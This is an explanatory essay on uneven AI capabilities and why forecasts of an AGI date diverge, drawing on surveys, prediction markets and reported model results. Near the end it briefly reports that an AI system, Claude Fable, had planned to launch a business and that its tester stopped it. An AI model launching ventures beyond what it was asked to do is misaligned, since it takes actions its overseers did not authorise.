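Fridman countered that human behaviour is easier to capture in digital form than the physical world, and his argument has held up better. Later in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he added that language is closer to Go than to the physical world, because possible sentences, though vast in number, are more constrained than what can happen to objects. Marcus partly agreed, but objected that a single word such as "on" covers an infinite number of physical arrangements. Both points have some support.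 Language models learned to predict and influence people largely from written records, but a model that can write fluently about a ball behind a brick may be unable to tell whether a video of one shows something physically possible.

The SimpleToM results show that the records were not enough for everything. Fridman thought that love, fear and insecurity could be explored in digital form, but Mineault and colleagues count emotional intelligence among the abilities missing from the data. AI's success at persuasion may come more from the number of claims it makes than from insight into people.

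Comparing the two abilities is also difficult because a written test is much closer to real psychological reasoning than to real physical reasoning. People persuade, comfort and deceive one another in writing every day, but physical tasks such as pouring a glass of water can't be done in writing. A system trained on text therefore has an advantage in psychological reasoning, which is little evidence of which ability is harder for machines in general.

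A fairer test would use the same video for physical and psychological reasoning. Researchers could film Sally's marble rolling behind one of two boxes while she is out of the room, then ask an AI system where the marble is and where Sally will look for it. They would also ask people both questions and compare the system's result on each with the human result. Both questions rely on the same scene, so errors in processing the video would be less likely to make one ability look worse than the other.

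### If AI does the research

People have to work on each of these gaps separately, but AI that could do AI research might work on them all at once. An AI that automated coding could write practice environments, simulators and tests for every weak ability, then run experiments to see which kind of training helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also describes a shortcut, in which AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from few examples and keep learning after release. That would help with many weaknesses together.

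AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a main sequence of milestones that starts with AI that fully automates coding and continues to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. By then, the gaps in cognitive abilities would have closed almost by definition. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

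Whether gains in coding lead to gains in other abilities depends partly on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that in the AI Futures model, superhuman research taste speeds up research further once coding is automated. METR's own model does not separate coding from research taste. If an AI can be good at coding without having research taste, it might write excellent code for badly chosen experiments.

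Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI's research taste is improving but still lags behind its coding. Wiblin reports that when the company's researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better one 64 per cent of the time. When they thought they had chosen well, models beat their choice only 20 per cent of the time. AI judged which direction was better.

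Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. If researchers tripled the efficiency of AI algorithms, a model of a given ability would need a third as much computing power to train, and on past trends the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so research effort would have to triple again for the next tripling of efficiency to come as quickly.

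So the loop sustains itself only if the better AI roughly triples research effort, a gain of about 15 per cent per point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

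The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average, and recent points have probably helped research more than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other numbers unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the current feedback would be strong enough. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what companies need to measure than for ruling out acceleration.

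The answer may not be obvious from the pace of progress either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and concludes that feedback can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such feedback.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not close the gaps. To keep going, it needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at running a café or handling a patient. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad, and expect any acceleration in the near term to be mostly narrow. AI might solve old problems in mathematics while making slow progress on messier work. The gaps would then widen at first, and would close only if the narrow progress also improved broad abilities.

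Faster programming also helps less when other parts of the work stay slow. Suppose half the time needed to improve a robot goes on programming and half on physical trials. AI that made the programming 100 times faster would reduce the total time by only about half. Better simulators could replace some of the trials, but researchers would still have to check them against real objects. An automated coder could quickly analyse brain recordings or think-aloud sessions, but researchers would first have to collect them from human participants.

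Computing power could become a bottleneck too. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress, and that a company with unlimited AI staff would still need chips to run experiments.

Money could ease some of these shortages. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. A company could use its income from coding to buy robots and pay people to take part in studies. This would help with the weaknesses that automated coding can't fix directly, but Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to work more slowly than the one in software.

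## What uneven progress means for an AGI date

Marcus concluded that human-level AI would not arrive on one day. People who still forecast a date for AGI have to decide, often without saying so, which abilities count and whether AI needs all of them or only most. Two forecasters who agree on when AI will gain each ability can therefore give AGI dates decades apart.

### All of the abilities or most of them

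Suppose a forecaster gives each ability an 80 per cent chance of reaching human level by a certain year. If AGI requires three abilities and they are independent, so that success on one is no evidence about the others, the chance of having all three by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. For ten abilities, it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. But if the abilities arrive together or not at all, the chance is 80 per cent however many there are.

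Real cases lie between these extremes. Many abilities benefit from the same chips, money and training methods, so success with one makes success with another more likely. But some abilities also need data or practice that does little for the rest.

In a simple model of the middle ground, the coming years go either well or badly for AI as a whole. Say there is a 75 per cent chance that they go well, in which case each ability has a 95 per cent chance of arriving. If they go badly, each has a 35 per cent chance. Each ability still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of AGI depends heavily on how many of the ten it requires.

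| AGI requires | Independent abilities | Partly shared luck | All arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 11% | 45% | 80% |
| At least eight | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| At least six | 97% | 77% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on requiring all the abilities. If the abilities are independent, changing "all ten" to "at least six" makes an unlikely event nearly certain. If they tend to arrive early or late together, the strict definition becomes easier to meet and the loose one harder, because a bad period delays nearly all of them.

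If AGI requires all ten abilities, it arrives when the last one does. If the abilities develop independently, the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent only once each ability has about a 93 per cent chance of having been achieved, which may be many years after each passes 50 per cent.

Something similar happens within a single job. Wiblin describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which models try to do a month's work in fields such as product management. Claude Fable did many specific things well but fully completed only about 3 per cent of the tasks. If each task had 20 independent requirements, a model that met each of them 84 per cent of the time would get that score.

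### Two dates from the same survey

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers collectively gave the first milestone a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and the second a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

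The newest survey moved both dates forward, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that people *could* build the machines, though respondents may have been thinking about deployment anyway.

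The survey paper gives no definite explanation for the size of the gap, but suggests that the different definitions and wording may account for some of it. Perhaps "every task" is abstract enough to answer from a general impression of AI, while "every occupation" makes people think of specific workers, such as nurses and plumbers. If so, people answering the second question are more likely to remember that the date depends on the ability AI is slowest to acquire.

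AI Impacts published the 2042 figure in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024, before coding agents could take on whole projects. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 in the analysis, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

The median participant in an online forecasting survey taken in 2025 expected human-level machine intelligence much earlier, in 2030, according to AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's definition requires AI to be better than people at every cognitive task but not at physical work, which may explain part of the difference. The participants may also have expected faster progress than published researchers generally do.

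Some surveys ask experts to predict what their colleagues will say in future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports the views of a panel of AI experts. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be sure that the scenario won't happen and still expect some colleagues to say it did. The institute first reported the figure as a probability and corrected the wording after criticism.

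### Waiting for an Atari game

Another way to avoid a vague definition is to list tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question posted by a user of the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires one unified system to pass four tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had passed three of them.

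| Test | Model that reportedly passed it |
|---|---|
| Passing for human in a text chat, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas, such as working out what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" | GPT-3 |
| Reaching the 75th percentile in SAT maths from images of the exam pages | GPT-4 |
| Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | None |

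The three passes belong to three different models, so they don't show that any single system meets even those three criteria. Today's models should have no trouble with the Winograd schemas and the SAT, but the single-system requirement mattered a lot when Anthony wrote the question. In 2020, GPT-3 could write and DeepMind's Agent57 could play Atari, but neither could do both. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says that those two systems settled the question in spirit and that Montezuma's Revenge has kept it open.

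The chat test may not be settled either. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it would be the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who notices a weakness can keep asking about it, whereas the SAT doesn't change when a model finds a shortcut. Whether GPT-4.5's pass counts therefore depends on how hard the judges looked for weaknesses.

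Still, Montezuma's Revenge is the one criterion that no general-purpose model is reported to have met. The game gives few rewards, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that learning an unfamiliar game is no longer the main obstacle. But Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps, which the turn-based ARC games don't. The question also requires someone to test the system and announce the result, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do that for a 1980s Atari game.

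This may explain why the median forecast for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and late July 2026, although AI improved quickly during that time. In August 2025 the median date was April 2027. Two months later, the median for Anthony's question was October 2027, and in late July 2026 Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028.

Metaculus also has a stricter question about the first "general" AI system, whose criteria include a two-hour chat with images and audio in which judges try to expose the machine. Its date moved the other way, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and then to October 2032 in July. Forecasters probably realised that the easier question could stay open for reasons that have little to do with how general AI is. If they had become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should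 have moved later.

Forecasts that use the same criteria can still give different dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter question onto a prediction market, where the expected year was 2036. Part of the difference may come from the type of average, since a few very late guesses raise an expected value more than a median.

### Faults, floors and peaks

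At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, two leading researchers drew very different conclusions from AI's unevenness. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, treats it as a fault that developers must fix before they reach AGI. Observer (2026) reports that he expects this to take five to eight years, putting it between 2031 and 2034. He also wants AI to plan over long periods, keep learning after its release, and show "true creativity", which in science includes asking the right question as well as answering it.

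For Hassabis, then, AGI arrives when AI gains the last missing ability. This is consistent with coding agents becoming useful without continual learning, because he is describing what general intelligence requires, not what is useful. His date is still open to challenge because it depends on several separate advances, and creativity has no agreed test, so people might never agree that the last advance had arrived.

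Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said two days later that there may be no "AGI moment" at all if AI stays jagged. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio thinks the idea of AI reaching the human level has become meaningless, because systems will be very weak at some things but have other abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands. He wants scientists to measure the dangerous abilities directly.

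Events since then support him on the last point. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI says Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build exploits for them largely by itself. The company restricted those abilities to a small group of vetted users without needing to decide whether Astra was AGI. The term is still useful for someone planning for the replacement of most office workers, who needs to know how broad a model's abilities are. A list of dangerous abilities won't help much with that.

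Morris and colleagues treat a system's level of AGI as a capability floor, set by its weakest relevant ability, with peaks where it performs better. They think AI with peaks in certain fields could transform society long before its floor is high enough to count as AGI. For example, a system might replace workers in one industry while remaining mediocre elsewhere.

They don't think a system's strongest abilities are enough by themselves. Without some minimal level of memory or planning, even outstanding mathematical ability probably won't have much effect, so the system's weakest abilities help predict when its strongest ones will start to matter. But anyone who tracks only the weakest abilities can miss a sudden jump in another ability, and they think an uneven system could take society by surprise this way.

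Their view of jobs is more speculative. A very jagged system may mostly work alongside people, who fill in its gaps. A smoother one might have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than human workers, and then replace many of them at once. If that is right, unevenness helps spread the disruption over time, and a system with few weak spots would come closest to causing it on a single day. Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay jagged, but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

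### Whether AGI is already here

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 that people may look back on "about this time", and perhaps this model, as when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts this with a statement from ARC Prize, on whose test Astra got its most striking score. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said that a nearly perfect score doesn't prove a system is AGI.

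The two statements differ less than the headlines suggest, because Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him. OpenAI doesn't claim on its launch page that Astra is AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

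OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is easier to meet than Hassabis's standard because it requires only "most" such work, but a game score is weak evidence that a system meets it. Business Standard reports more relevant results for Astra, which scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows. But without human scores on the same tests, nobody can tell whether Astra is better or worse than the people who do such work.

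Mollick also used the word "most" when he asked, in his newsletter One Useful Thing in November 2026, whether Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. The question leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. His answer was "almost", or "Jagged AGI".

In Mollick's tests, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games at the first attempt, apparently without any public instructions. It also wrote a study of how fees affect the number of new companies that he thought, at first sight, was better than second-year doctoral students' work. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When asked to make a famously hard literature course enjoyable, it produced an accurate but joyless website with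 tests, then a children's game about ringing bells. It could fix each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick had noticed it.

Fable still fell short mostly in taste and in checking its own work. This looks more like one weakness that affects many tasks than a list of missing skills. If so, fixing it could improve many tasks at once, but until then a person has to supervise all of them. Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, so the results are better as examples than as a measurement. He also stopped Fable from launching the business it had planned, so the hardest test of its independence never took place.

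Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* attributes some of the disagreement about AGI to two different scales, how general a system is and how good it is. Early language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares about generality and thinks AGI arrived with those models. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the idea of AGI, finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

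Researchers disagree about whether AGI exists even when they are given a definition. In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 of them about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 22.3 per cent thought such AI already existed and 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, yet 52.4 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but if a fifth of researchers think AGI has already arrived and the rest don't, there is no clear way to tell when a forecast of it has come true.

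### One day, a few years or a threshold

Uneven progress is a good reason to doubt that AI will reach human level at everything on the same day, but it doesn't imply that the process will take decades. How long it takes depends on the size of the gaps and how fast the weaker abilities improve, so a very uneven system could still become fully human-level within a few years. For example, most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed in about six months.

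The best evidence for broad progress comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether AI improves suddenly on narrow sets of tasks, like a crashing wave, or gradually on many at once, like a rising tide. Experienced workers evaluated AI's performance more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. The researchers found mostly gradual, broad improvement. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.

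If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most of these tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. That would be a fairly short time for progress across such a huge range of work. The trend also counts against AGI arriving on a single day, since steady improvement has no obvious point at which to say it has arrived.

But the tasks were all text-based and suitable for language models, and "success" meant work that was just good enough. It also matters whether the remaining failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Wiblin cites a METR rule of thumb that, among tasks a model completes half the time, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group. If the failures in 2030 cluster in the same way, some tasks will still need a person every time.

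The gaps were still wide in late 2026. *AI #196*, a November issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same issue calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. The assessment of writing is one commentator's judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all abilities are about to reach the same level.

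Wiblin thinks nobody knows how many abilities AI needs before it can improve itself without people. It might need to match a star researcher's insight, or it might only need to be adequate at some parts of the job if it is fast and there are many copies. This is why he finds fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. Needing fewer abilities would bring the date forward even if each one improved at the same rate.

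Uneven progress also doesn't rule out a single, well-defined threshold. A learner driver may master steering in a week and parallel parking after two months, but still passes the driving test on one particular day. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a similar test for AI, the "Turing-AGI Test", because he thinks AGI has become a term of hype and that the traditional Turing test can't detect it reliably.

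A threshold gives people a date they can check, but the date is only as useful as the test. A driving test works because it resembles driving. Metaculus's four criteria for "weakly general AI" are fairly clear, but the arrival date now depends on the one that involves a video game. A better threshold would come from a practical question, such as whether an AI can do a particular job for a year without supervision, and would be used to answer only that question.

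### Forecasting one milestone at a time

The alternative is to give each milestone its own date. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also did this for some milestones. Its respondents collectively gave at least a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach several of them by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work.

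An advantage of such forecasts is that they can soon be checked. In the 2025 survey by AI Futures, the typical forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Forecasters who had only predicted AGI in 2030 would not have learned any of this by the end of the year.

Asking about milestones separately also shows where people disagree. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the US public with staff at Anthropic, which published the survey. Among US adults, 39 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 per cent of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, 91 per cent expected the first and over half expected the second.

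The public's expectations are therefore uneven too. Perhaps people know the awkward parts of their own jobs but not of a Nobel laureate's. Or they may have noticed that an AI could make one discovery by being very good at one thing, whereas doing most of a job requires being reasonably good at many things. A question about AGI would not have shown this difference in expectations.

Some milestones also matter whether or not the others are reached. One is AI doing most of the work in AI research, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes as close at the leading companies.

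This method loses the connection to the larger question of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted that year's results about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did little to show whose long-term view was right. Forecasters also tend to choose milestones they can measure, and messy work is hard to measure. Wiblin complains that no current test can show whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, though he considers this one of the most important questions for predicting AI's effects.

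A list of milestones can also make AI look more complete than any one system is, because different models may reach different milestones and a new model can be worse at something than the last. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. If AGI has to be one system, a milestone that an older model reached may no longer count.

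Finally, separate forecasts don't combine into one date unless people also say how the milestones depend on one another. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecasts were October 2027 for weakly general AI, June 2033 for a stricter kind of general AI, and about 33 months after weakly general AI for superintelligence. The first and last of these together put superintelligence in the summer of 2030, three years before the stricter kind of general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, but no single forecaster could sensibly believe all three forecasts.

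Forecasters could avoid this by asking the same people about the intervals directly. For example, they could ask how likely AI is to match most adults at handling everyday objects within two years of matching them at predicting what other people will do. The answers would show how far apart people expect the abilities to arrive, even if they disagree about when the first will arrive.
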